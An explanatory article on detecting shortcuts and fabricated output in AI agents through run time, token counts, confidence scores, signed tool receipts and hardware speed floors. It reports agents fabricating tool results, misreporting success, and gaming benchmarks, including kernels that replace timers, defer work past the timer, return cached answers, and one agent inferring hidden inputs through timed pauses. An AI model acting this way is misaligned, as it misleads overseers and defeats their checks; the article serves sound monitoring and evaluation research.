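# Execution time, token counts and confidence as signs of shortcuts and fabricated output in AI agents

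## What time, token counts and confidence record in an agent run

An AI agent is a large language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web search, a database or a computer's command line. Agents write software, answer research questions and handle customer requests, often with nobody watching each step. The person who set the task sees a final answer, which may depend on work the agent never did, such as running a test or opening a document. Checking the work itself takes time and sometimes expertise. It is much easier to record how long each run took, how many tokens it used (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and how much it cost. Recording the model's confidence takes some extra effort. If unusual values of these measures reliably indicated that the agent had skipped work, exploited a loophole or made something up, they would provide a very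 easy check.

### The loop and its trace

An agent run is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the final answer. Most current agents work in a loop called ReAct, for "reasoning and acting". *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop turn by turn. The model reads the whole history so far, then writes reasoning (its chain of thought), a message, one or more tool calls, or a mixture of these. A tool call is a request for an action such as a search or a shell command. The harness, which is the program around the model, executes the request and adds the result to the history. The model then reads the longer history and writes again. When a run ends normally, the model's last reply contains no tool call.

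The model only writes text. A search or test runs only when the harness acts on the model's request, so the model can write "the tests pass" whether or not any test has run.

The log of all this is called the trace, which differs from a "reasoning trace", a common name for a model's chain of thought. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) represents everything an agent might do as a graph with branches and loops. Each request takes one path through the graph, and the trace records the events along that path. A team that runs agents in production, writing for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), wants the trace to include every model call, tool call and handover to a sub-agent, with the timing and cost of each. They hope to learn from it, among other things, whether the agent did what it said it did.

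How detailed the timings are depends on who runs the model. Yuan and colleagues served two open-weight models on their own hardware and placed a gateway between agent and model, so they could time reading and writing separately in each request. Customers of a hosted model often get little more than start and end times and token counts. Some providers also hide the chain of thought but still bill for it as output. Reasoning can be a large share of that output. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, it made up 46 to 68% of output tokens for Google's Gemma in its thinking mode and 29 to 41% for Alibaba's Qwen.

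### Where the time goes

Elapsed time has four parts: waiting (for the network, or for a free place on the server), reading the input, writing the output, and tool time. Ismayilov (2026), in *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing*, folds waiting and reading into a single delay before the first token appears, which gives a formula simple enough to use by hand:

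time for one model call = delay + (output tokens ÷ writing speed)

Tool time is the duration of each tool call multiplied by the number of calls, on the assumption that they run one after another.

Suppose an agent makes five model calls: one to plan, three that each request a tool, and one to write the answer. Each call has a delay of 0.5 seconds and produces 300 tokens at 60 tokens a second, so it takes 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 seconds, and all five take 27.5 seconds. Three tool calls of 2 seconds each add 6 seconds. The run takes 33.5 seconds, and the model spends 25 of them generating tokens.

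Writing takes so much of the total because a model reads its input tokens in parallel but produces its output tokens one by one. *A Task Decomposition and Planning Framework for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) gives rough formulas for both. For a model with P parameters, reading takes about 2P/F seconds per token, where F is the number of operations the chip performs per second. Writing takes about 2P/B seconds per token, where B is the number of bytes the chip can fetch from memory per second, because the chip has to load the model's weights again for every token. For a model with 30 billion parameters handling one request at a time on a chip with F = 6 × 10¹⁴ and B = 3 × 10¹², reading a token takes 0.1 milliseconds and writing one takes 20 milliseconds, which is 200 times as long.

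Yuan and colleagues found that writing output took 91 to 98.6% of the model's time, provided the server had enough memory to keep the already processed history. In the same runs, the model accounted for 71 to 98% of total time, but this share varies between studies. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports 40 to 45% for coding tasks of 5 to 11 minutes, with another 31 to 48% of the time spent starting the agent and its container. Chang and colleagues measured ten applications, and in five of them tools and environments took the largest share of the time or tied for it. These results can all be right because, as Chang and colleagues point out, the same application can appear to be limited by the model when the model is slow, and by its tools when the sandbox (the sealed-off computer on which an agent runs its commands) is slow.

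Tool times also vary widely. On BrowseComp, a set of web-browsing tasks, *SPORK* (2026) reports a median of 1.19 seconds per tool call, but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more. A single tool call in the trace may cover all the work of a second agent. In Yuan and colleagues' runs on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions, these delegated calls averaged between 5 and 15 minutes.

Total time is therefore of little use on its own. An agent that invented the three tool results in the worked example would save 6 seconds, but would use them up again by writing 120 tokens for each result. A difference would show in the timings of individual steps.

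### Input tokens and cost

A model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so the harness sends the history again every time. If the first prompt has s tokens and the history grows by a tokens from one call to the next, then n calls read

n·s + a·n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. Let the run above start from 2,000 tokens and grow by 1,000 at each step. Its five calls read 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 tokens, or 20,000 altogether, against 1,500 written. A run of fifty such calls reads 1,325,000 tokens: ten times the calls, 66 times the input. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, who studied eight models on real software bugs, speak of exponential growth. With steps of even size it is quadratic, which is steep enough.

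The cost of a run depends on these counts and on the price of each kind of token. Output costs the most, fresh input costs less, and input that the provider has already processed and cached costs the least. For OpenAI's GPT-5, Bai and colleagues list $10 per million output tokens, $1.25 per million fresh input tokens and $0.125 per million cached ones. If the cache works perfectly, the five-call run costs about 2.4 cents, including 1.5 cents for output. The fifty-call run costs about 37 cents, and rereading the cached history costs slightly more (16 cents) than writing output (15 cents), although a cached token costs one-eightieth as much as an output token. In actual runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were the largest cost in every phase of the work.

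So time mostly depends on how much the model writes, while cost in long runs mostly depends on how much history is in its input. A skipped step can therefore change the token count much more than the time. If the agent in the fifty-call run never opens a 10,000-token file that it should have opened at the second call, the input total is 480,000 tokens lower, because the file would have been in the input of 48 later calls. That is more than a quarter of the 1,805,000 input tokens the run would have used with the file in its history. The run time might differ by only a few seconds.

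### What the confidence signals measure

Traces don't include confidence by default. It can be calculated from the probability the model assigns to each token it writes. The average over an answer, usually of the logarithms, measures how likely the wording was under the model. Agreement between samples is the share of repeated attempts at a question that arrive at the same answer, so seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. Stated confidence is a number the model writes on request. For example, Bai and colleagues had agents forecast their own token use and attach a confidence between 0 and 1.

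Not every provider releases token probabilities, and measuring agreement multiplies the computation a run needs by the number of samples. A more basic limit is that all of these numbers concern the answer, and none depends on whether a tool ran. A model could report high confidence in a result it invented, particularly if that result is the likely one.

### Four faults

Suppose an agent is asked to repair a program and confirm that its tests pass. If it writes "all 42 tests pass" without having run them, that is fabrication, which means stating a result it never obtained. If it reports the program as repaired while the program still crashes, that is a false success. If it rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes, that is reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the score. Reward hacking and copying a leaked answer are both shortcuts, a broader term for ways of reaching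 an accepted result without doing the intended work. If the agent reads the code, tries a repair, runs the real tests and gets it wrong, that is an ordinary error.

One run can contain several of these at once. The invented test report, for example, is very likely a false success as well. But they call for different responses. Ordinary errors are expected on hard tasks, so a warning sign that doesn't distinguish them from fabrication is of limited use.

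Standard ways of looking for faults can also miss shortcuts. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses an existing definition that counts a step as anomalous only if the run failed and correcting that step would have made it succeed. A run that passes its tests because the agent tampered with them did not fail, so it has no anomalous step under this definition. Wang and colleagues find the definition too narrow for a similar reason, which is that a run can succeed and still contain invented reasoning. Time and token counts are appealing largely because they are available for every run, whatever its score.

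### The premise and its opposite

The case for treating low numbers as suspicious rests on the premise that real work takes a minimum amount of time and tokens, so a run that falls below the minimum did not do the work. For example, three 2-second tool calls made one after another take 6 seconds, so a run that finished in 4 seconds cannot have made all three.

The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on knowing the minimum. Had the agent sent all three requests at once, 2 seconds would have been enough, and a stored result can come back even faster. Some tasks can also legitimately be done quickly, because the model can answer without looking anything up or finds the bug in the first file it opens. The premise looks stronger for single steps with a firm physical or procedural minimum than for whole tasks, where nobody knows how little work might have been enough.

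An agent in difficulty may instead use more time and tokens, because it retries, rereads and repeats steps. Yuan and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both found that failed runs tend to be larger. Both patterns can occur together, with skipped work at the low end and struggle at the high end. A single cut-off would then miss one of them, and a plain correlation between success and time or token use could be near zero even though both effects were real.

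### An older case: guessing in human tests

Educational testing has relied on the same premise for almost three decades. When a test carries no consequences, some people click an answer without reading the question, and the short response times recorded by computer-based tests help identify these answers. *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* applies a common rule that counts an answer as a rapid guess if it took less than a fixed percentage of the average time for that question, such as 10, 15 or 20%.

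The rule sometimes fails because the response times of guessers and of people who make an effort overlap. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen et al., 2026) reports that various threshold methods misclassified 8.0 to 16.4% of answers in an earlier experiment by the same researchers. For the new study, they simulated the problem, partly with values estimated from real test data. The median time was about 1.8 seconds for engaged answers and 90 milliseconds for thoughtless guesses. In a harder variant, meant to cover people who glance at the question and give up, the median for guesses was 665 milliseconds.

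Those distributions help explain the measures researchers use to judge any detector. The table assumes that one answer in ten is a rapid guess and that the tester flags every answer given in under 665 milliseconds. Its figures are calculated from the distributions and are not results that Holopainen and colleagues report.

| Measure | Meaning | Thoughtless guesses | Guesses after a glance |
|---|---|---|---|
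| Recall | Share of the rapid guesses that the tester flags | 91% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of the engaged answers that the tester flags | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Precision | Share of the flagged answers that really are rapid guesses | 82% | 71% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random rapid guess is faster than a random engaged answer | 0.97 | 0.74 |

For agents, bad runs correspond to rapid guesses and good runs to engaged answers. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad run as more suspicious than a random good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC is convenient for comparing signals because it needs no cut-off, and it does not depend on how common bad runs are.

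Precision depends heavily on how common thoughtless guesses are. If only one answer in a hundred were a thoughtless guess, the same cut-off would still have a recall of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, but its precision would drop from 82% to 29%, so seven out of ten alarms would wrongly flag someone.

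## Tool results that arrive too fast or were never requested

Some tool calls have a firm minimum duration. A request to a weather service, for example, has to travel to a distant server and back, so a result that appears almost instantly probably came from somewhere else. A rule that flags such results is easy to write, but it mostly detects a different fault from the one its developers first intended it to detect.

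### A minimum time for each tool

agentguard, an open-source Python library, wraps an agent's tools in automatic checks, including one on how long each call takes. According to agentguard's *Hallucination Detection*, a guide for users, a developer gives each tool an expected range, such as 100 to 5,000 milliseconds for a weather lookup. The library then times every call. If a result comes back after 0.3 milliseconds, the library counts this as a sign of fabrication, because no network request could have finished so quickly.

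Besides timing, the library checks that the result contains every field the developer listed, such as temperature and humidity, and that it matches certain text patterns. It also counts some common defaults as suspicious, such as a temperature of exactly 72 degrees or a customer called John Doe. The library combines these signals into a score between 0 and 1. By default, it retries the call if the score is above 0.5 and raises an error if it is above 0.8. In the guide's example, a weather result that took 0.3 milliseconds and had no humidity field scores 0.85.

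agentguard's *Response Verification*, another guide to the library, gives a formula for the score:

score = 0.3 × timing + 0.3 × missing fields + 0.2 × patterns + 0.2 × unusual values

Each signal runs from 0 to 1, so even an impossible duration adds only 0.3 to the score, which is not enough to reach the alarm threshold of 0.6 that the guide suggests for general use. The guide reports a score of 0.87 for the weather example, but its own formula gives at most 0.6, because the result fits the expected pattern and there are no earlier values to compare it with. It seems safest to read the score as a rough ranking rather than a probability.

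agentguard's *Verification Engine* describes a newer version that does aim for a probability, using Bayes' theorem. Each signal has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the signal appears with fabricated results than with real ones. The default is 3.5 for an implausible duration and 12 for a missing field. Suppose that one result in a hundred is fabricated, so the odds are 1 to 99. An implausible duration changes them to 3.5 to 99, a probability of 3.4%. If a field is missing as well, the odds become 42 to 99, or about 30%, and the library flags the result but doesn't block it. (These figures leave out small corrections for signals that do not fire.) On the library's own numbers, then, time is fairly weak evidence.

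### What the timer measures

A more basic problem is that the timer runs only while the harness is running the tool, so it can time only the tool's own output. If the model writes a weather report without calling the tool, the timer never starts. The *Response Verification* guide states that its check inspects only what the function returned and cannot detect a fact that the model made up in its text.

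An impossibly fast result usually points to a fault in the software around the model. A developer may have left a mock in place (a stand-in function that returns fixed data during tests), or a misconfigured cache may be answering instead of the real service. The library's current package page describes the check as a way to find such problems. An agent connected to a forgotten mock will report made-up weather, but it did call its tool, so the tool is what needs repair.

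Timing the model's own writing would not make the rule work either. At the earlier example's 60 tokens a second, an invented weather report of 30 tokens takes half a second to write, which is well within the expected range. The *Hallucination Detection* guide wrongly assumes that an invented result appears instantly.

The rule also produces false alarms. A cache can return a stored result in under 2 milliseconds, and reading a local file can take less than one. The library's developers recommend a lower minimum for such tools, for example 0.01 milliseconds for a cache, and the newer version has a separate setting for tools that never use the network. These adjustments make sense, but a minimum of 0.01 milliseconds rules out almost nothing. The rule is most useful for a tool that must contact an outside system every time, because a result that arrives too fast can show that the tool did not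 make contact.

### Results without a call

When a model writes a tool result itself, the evidence is the missing tool call, so detecting it doesn't require timing data. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) counted such cases for 13 agents that used simulated tools for weather, calendars and medical records. Most of the agents were built on older models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash. Ten agents attempted 200 tasks each, and three attempted 50 each.

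Gurram's rule marks a run as fabricated if the agent obtained no tool output but its answer states a result or an action that could only have come from a tool. The rule doesn't count empty answers, placeholders, refusals or statements of what the agent is about to do. Under this rule, the 13 agents' fabrication rates ranged from 0 to 42.5% of runs. The table shows seven of these agents. Its last column uses labels from GPT-4.1-mini, a second language model that judged the same answers.

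| Model | Runs without a tool call | Runs fabricated, by the rule | Runs without a call that the judge called fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 95% | 38.5% | 69% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 42.5% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 14.5% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 40.5% | 18.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30% | 6.5% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 11.0% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.0% | no such runs |

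Across the 13 agents, the fabrication rate and the share of runs without a tool call have a rank correlation of 0.88. Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because an agent that always obtains tool output can never count as fabricating. The last column is more informative. In total, 734 runs contained no tool call, and the judge found fabrication in 437 of them, or 60%. A missing call is therefore a strong reason to look at a run, but how often it accompanies fabrication varies a lot between models. Runs without a call were nearly always fabricated for GPT-4.1-mini, but only about a quarter of the time for GPT-4o-mini.

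Checking the answer as well as the log makes the alarm more precise. Measured against the judge's labels on those 734 runs, Gurram's rule had a precision of 96.4% and a recall of 66.3%. Because it missed cases, the rates in the third column are lower bounds. For Gemini-2.0-Flash, the judge's labels raise the rate from 38.5% to 65.5%. However, the judge is a language model, and Gurram treats the comparison as provisional until people have labelled the same runs.

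A flaw in the harness explains most of these cases. The harness required the model to write a tool request on a line marked as an action and its conclusion on a line marked as the final answer, but it allowed both in one response. When the model wrote both, it filled in the result it expected from the tool. The harness then gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before executing the action. Among the commercial models, this happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which no tool ran.

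An auditor who searched only the model's text in those 462 runs would find a tool request in each and could conclude that the agent had used its tool. Only the harness's record of executed calls shows that it hadn't. The flaw also means that the rates depend on the harness as well as the model. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool requests. Gurram suggests using that format, making the model stop after each action, or rejecting any final answer that follows an action the harness has not executed.

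Checking only the final answer would have missed much of this. On another set of 306 runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% under a simple test that checked whether the answer contained words from a reference text. The references described the task but did not contain the correct values, so an invented forecast for the right city could pass. When Gurram checked the executed calls, their arguments and the reported values, the score fell to 5.6%. The agent had run no tool in 94% of those runs.

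The simulated tools probably matter less than the harness. In a pilot, four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. The fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, well inside the margin of 10 percentage points that Gurram had set in advance. GPT-4.1 was an exception. Its rate fell by 8.8 points with real tools, and the uncertainty around that figure extended beyond the margin. The pilot's rates are not directly comparable with those in the table because it used different tasks and a looser definition of fabrication. It counted any confident answer without a successful tool call, although some tasks were general questions that a model might answer correctly from memory.

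### Bad data from a real call

Counting tool calls does not catch an agent that makes the call, gets nothing usable back and reports a result anyway. The trace still contains a request, an execution and a normal duration. Gurram's runtime monitor, which can stop an agent after repeated tool errors, would also miss a bad result that comes back marked as a success. Two studies from 2026 deliberately created such failures.

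Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, wrote 1,024 requests for values held in fictional company systems, such as a bank balance or a product's stock level. They forced the model to call a tool and made every call return something unusable. The tool might report an error or a timeout, or it might report success but return a corrupted balance of "#Zx!!", a redacted field or an empty result. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value that the result could not support, or if it declined and gave a false reason, such as not being allowed to look up balances.

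Most of the results are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 requests that the tool was designed to answer. With a typical set of instructions for a deployed agent, 14.10% of responses were dishonest, and almost all of these presented an unsupported value. The rate was 10.17% with neutral instructions and 24.67% with the instructions that ship with CrewAI, a framework for building agents, though the CrewAI test used a somewhat different procedure. Some responses counted as fabrication are fairly mild, such as telling a user that the balance is "#Zx!!", where the agent invented nothing and the user would notice.

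*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) used longer tasks and more realistic tools. It tested four agents (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) on 30 tasks with real files, real databases, a local web server and a command line. The researchers inserted one of nine kinds of fault into each run. Every task had another route to the answer, so an agent could recover. A separate model compared each final answer with the known correct one.

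Across 2,100 runs with a fault, the agents gave the correct answer in 45.6% and admitted failure or gave no answer in 37.1%. In the remaining 17.3%, they confidently stated something wrong or unsupported. DeepSeek-V4 did this in 5.5% of its runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. In one run, the tool returned only half of the rows, and the agent added them up and reported $32,000 as the total for all rows. The true revenue was $48,750. This kind of fabrication seems more dangerous than a garbled balance because nothing about the answer looks wrong.

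The table compares similar faults in the two studies. It shows dishonest responses under the typical instructions in Sethi and colleagues' study, and confidently wrong answers in Kaynar and colleagues' study.

| What the tool returned | Sethi and colleagues | Kaynar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A timeout | 0.0% | 14.7% |
| A server or network error | 0.0% | 13.9% |
| Permission denied | not tested | 15.3% |
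| A redacted value, marked as a success | 45.3% | not tested |
| Corrupted or malformed data | 23.3% | 16.4% |
| A result cut short | 3.5% | 38.3% |

Truncated results produced the lowest rate among the unannounced failures in Sethi and colleagues' study and the highest rate of any fault in Kaynar and colleagues' study. The difference is probably due to what remained after the cut. Sethi and colleagues removed the requested value, so the model had nothing to report. Kaynar and colleagues returned a shorter list of valid-looking rows, which an agent could easily mistake for the whole list. Their 38.3% may be an underestimate for lists that were actually shortened, since it includes runs in which the fault never occurred or changed nothing.

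Both studies suggest that models fabricate much less when they are told about the failure. In the study by Sethi and colleagues, dishonest responses disappeared when the tool reported an error. Kaynar and colleagues interrupted the same tool at the same point and varied only what it returned. The agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result and 16.0% after a clear statement that the data was unavailable. Between partial data and the clear statement, the rate fell from 25% to zero for DeepSeek-V4 but only from 37% to 33% for Llama-3.1-8B.

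So an explicit error message reduces fabrication but does not always prevent it. The complete success in the study by Sethi and colleagues may be partly due to its simple tasks. Their model needed one value from one tool, so after an error it could do little except report the failure. In the longer tasks, an agent that got an error could still try other files and tools, which gave it more opportunities to go wrong.

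### Retries and instructions

A low retry count is associated with fabrication but is a poor warning sign of it. Kaynar and colleagues looked at faults that persisted when the agent tried again. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for agents that repeated it three or more times. But 1,322 of the 1,535 runs had at most one retry, and 45.1% of those ended with the correct answer. If all 1,322 were flagged, 21% of the flagged runs would contain fabrication, compared with 19% of all runs.

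Agents usually don't retry a call that returns misleading data, so there are no retries to count. When the fault produced partial or malformed results, the agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion": the agent accepts the bad data immediately and bases its answer on it. Removing the chain of thought raised the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 25.6% but barely changed the share of correct answers.

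An instruction never to invent a value lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but it didn't help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. Agents may not report missing data because they haven't noticed it. Sethi and colleagues had more success with a specific instruction that listed what counts as a failed retrieval and required the model to write, before answering, whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%.

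The status line is also easy for a program to read. When the model wrote FAILED, its response was honest in more than 99% of cases, and when it left the line out, it fabricated in nearly half. Every request in this benchmark involves a failure, so the result doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model reject good data. The list of failures also covers only errors, empty results and unreadable text, which are fairly visible. The same line may not help when a tool returns half a table of valid sales figures.

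Another approach is to convert hidden failures into explicit errors before the model reads them, which Sethi and colleagues propose as future work. The less prominent parts of agentguard already do something close to this. For example, a rule that the temperature must be a number would reject "#Zx!!" or a redacted field, and the library would raise an error in place of the bad value. These content checks seem more useful against fabrication than the time limit, but they too would accept a shortened table in which every row is valid.

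### Signed tool receipts

Even when a trace can settle a claim, someone has to compare the agent's answer with the trace and trust that the trace is accurate. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes a signed receipt for every tool call. The software that runs the tool writes the receipt, and the model cannot forge it.

A receipt contains an identifier, the name of the tool, the time and duration of the call, and the number of results. It also contains hashes of the input and output, and facts taken from the output, such as the sender of an email. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Finally, the software combines several of these items with a secret key, which the model never receives, to produce a signature. Anyone who has the key can recompute the signature and confirm that the signed items are unaltered.

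Suppose the agent answers that Alice sent three emails. Basu's system requires the model to label this claim as coming directly from a tool and to cite a receipt. A program then looks up the receipt, checks its signature, and compares the sender and number of emails in the claim with those on the receipt. If the receipt does not exist, the agent has cited a call that never happened. If it records five emails, the agent has misreported the result. The model uses a separate label for inferences, such as "Alice seems worried", and the program only checks that the facts behind them exist.

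Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It detected 94.2% of references to calls that never ran and 87.6% of wrong counts, and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. These are good results, but Basu created the errors by editing correct answers, for instance by inserting a reference to a non-existent call. In practice, an agent may make up a temperature, for example, without citing any call. The system also relies on the model to label its responses, and compliance ranged from about 85% for open-weight models to 92% for Claude. The system treats unlabelled responses as unsupported.

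Basu's signature covers the identifier, tool name, hashes and time of the call, but not the duration or the number of results. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change a duration from 0.3 to 300 milliseconds and the signature would still be valid. Including the duration and the number of results in the signature would fix this.

A signature is not always necessary. Gurram used ordinary logs to find hundreds of missing calls, which worked because the harness wrote the logs and the model could not alter them. Signatures are more valuable when an agent can edit files on the machine that stores its logs, or when one company has to rely on another's records. The type of signature also matters. ZeroClaw is an agent program that uses Basu's idea, and its documentation, *Tool Receipts*, says outsiders cannot verify its receipts because that requires the secret key. IETF's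 *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working proposal for an internet standard), instead has the issuer sign with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Who reports the result also matters. *PCM* (2026), a design for messages between agents, marks results that the agent reports itself differently from those that a separate program obtains and reports. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives the request signs the receipt, so the agent's owner doesn't have to rely on the agent's own software. For example, a bank would sign a record of the payment it made.

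Matching receipts to claims in ordinary prose is harder. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and signs a receipt for each call. The receipt records whether the call succeeded, ran and failed, or was rejected by the tool before running. A small language model then finds sentences that claim a completed action, and the program checks each claim against the receipts. In a test on 60 agent replies, it caught 25 of the 26 with unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the other 34, a false-alarm rate of 38%. At these rates, if only 5% of replies contained an unsupported claim, about 12% of the alarms would be correct.

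An agent's answer can still be wrong when its receipts match perfectly. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actions with Receipts* that a valid record can be attached to the wrong claim, so they link each claim to the exact passage and steps that produced it. ZeroClaw's documentation notes that receipts don't help if the agent answered from memory when it should have looked something up, since there is no call to record. Maxwell's system does not protect against a tool that falsely reports success. The agent that added up only half of the sales table could have shown a valid receipt for its query, since the call took place and the output matched its hash. Its total of 32,000 was also the correct sum of the rows it received.

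## Programs that appear faster than the hardware permits

Some agents are used to make other programs run faster, usually kernels, the short programs that do the heavy arithmetic of AI models on graphics processors (GPUs). The agent rewrites a kernel, and a harness then checks the output and measures how long the new version takes to run, not how long the agent worked. Anyone can calculate a kernel's minimum run time from the size of the problem and the speed of the chip, so it is more reliable than the minimum for a tool call, which depends on a developer's estimate.

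### A minimum set by the chip

A kernel has to do arithmetic, and it has to move data between the chip and its memory. A GPU can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the limit:

minimum time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Suppose a kernel multiplies two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations and move 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second. Each entry of the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole product takes about 2 × 4096³, or 1.37 × 10¹¹, operations. At peak speed, these take 0.137 milliseconds. The chip also has to read two matrices and write one. At 2 bytes per number, it moves 1.01 × 10⁸ bytes, which takes 0.030 milliseconds. The kernel can't finish faster than the larger of these two times, about 0.14 milliseconds.

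If the harness reports 0.02 milliseconds, the kernel would have had to run at almost seven times the chip's peak speed. Some methods multiply matrices with fewer operations than the standard one, but they still have to read both inputs and write the result, which alone takes 0.03 milliseconds. The kernel therefore cannot have done the full computation in 0.02 milliseconds.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, calculates this floor automatically for 235 kernels from 124 AI models. Its tool counts the operations in a reference program and the bytes that program must move, assuming that intermediate results never leave the chip. For one kernel, a matrix product followed by an addition, the floor is 0.06 milliseconds. A submission scores 0.5 if it matches an already optimised version and 1 if it reaches the floor. If it appears faster than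 the floor, the researchers recheck their calculation and inspect the code for cheating. The harness also clears the chip's cache before each timed run, because data left over from the previous run would make reading the inputs look too fast.

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, do the same for Huawei's Ascend chips, with a more detailed model of the hardware. Six units on these chips can work at the same time, some doing arithmetic and others moving data. For each of 1,060 test cases, they estimate how long each unit would need and take the longest time. They then look for the way of organising the work that makes this time shortest. Moving data sets the limit in 63% of the cases.

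### How often agents cheat on speed

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster kernels for KernelBench, a set of 250 GPU tasks, and rewarded it for measured speed. At first, the timer covered only part of the GPU's work, and 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) exploited this by doing some of their work outside that part. The average program seemed to be 18 times as fast as the original, although the computation itself was no faster. The researchers then made the timer wait for all the work to finish. The final system has an average speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42.

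They also remeasured any unusually large speedup on a second GPU, and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10%. This removes measurement errors, but a program that makes the timer read too low on one GPU will usually do the same on the other. To find cheating, they had a second language model examine the code whenever the reward jumped. Users on GitHub still found a trick the researchers had missed, in which programs delayed the calculation until the timer had stopped.

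Lin and colleagues found several kinds of cheating when they ran their own optimising agents on SOL-ExecBench. They rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The "other" row in the table is the remainder after subtracting the four kinds for which they give counts.

| What the submission did | Number | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
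| Replaced the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Did work where the timer did not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returned a stored result from an earlier run | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

Checks during the run and a language model that read the code caught these submissions, though the model may have flagged some honest programs and missed some cheats. Lin and colleagues don't say how many of the submissions also ran faster than the floor, so the figures show that cheating was common but not how reliably a run time below the floor indicates cheating.

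*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. The researchers tested three open-weight models on subsets of the benchmark's 722 CPU and GPU kernels. Of 10,633 graded submissions, automatic checks flagged 54 (0.5%) for a person to inspect. One check was a time floor; others looked for speedups above a cap (2,000 times on a CPU and 16,000 times on a GPU), use of the wrong processor, and suspicious instructions in the code. The paper doesn't break down the 54 by check either.

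The inspected cases had little to do with impossible speed. Two programs secretly used the GPU in a test meant for the CPU. In another, the agent tried to discover the hidden inputs, but it could see only the speedup that the harness reported. It submitted code that paused for a time calculated from those inputs, so that it could work them out from the reported speedup. The attempt failed because the final grade used different inputs, and the agent's final program was about as fast as the original.

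The two rates are hard to compare because the 54 submissions were only suspicious, while Lin and colleagues counted rejections, and the models and tasks differed. HPCAgent-Bench also gives agents less opportunity to cheat, because a separate program does the timing and the final inputs are secret. When Budanaz and colleagues relaxed these rules and used fixed inputs, one program achieved a speedup of 5,309 times by storing its answer. On new inputs, its speedup was 20 times.

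### Honest programs below the floor

Gao and colleagues list three possible explanations for a time below the limit: an error in deriving the limit, a feature of the chip that their model leaves out, or an exploit of the measurement. They send every such case for review. Their score rises above 1 for times below the limit, so an exploit that reviewers missed would score higher than a perfect program.

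Some errors arise when the floor counts unnecessary work. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The reference program does the full multiplication. Li and colleagues' model wrote a program that only multiplies each row by the corresponding diagonal entry, which made it 64 times as fast. This is a real improvement of the kind the benchmark is meant to encourage.

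For a 4096 × 4096 matrix on the chip in the earlier example, the minimum time calculated from the reference program would still be 0.14 milliseconds. The better program only has to read one matrix and write one, which takes about 0.02 milliseconds, a time that would be impossible for a full product. Copying a stored result of the same size takes just as long, so someone has to read the code to tell whether the program is better or is cheating.

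Lin and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their tool. It uses the sizes of the matrices but not the values in them, so it can miss savings possible when the data are repetitive or have a special structure.

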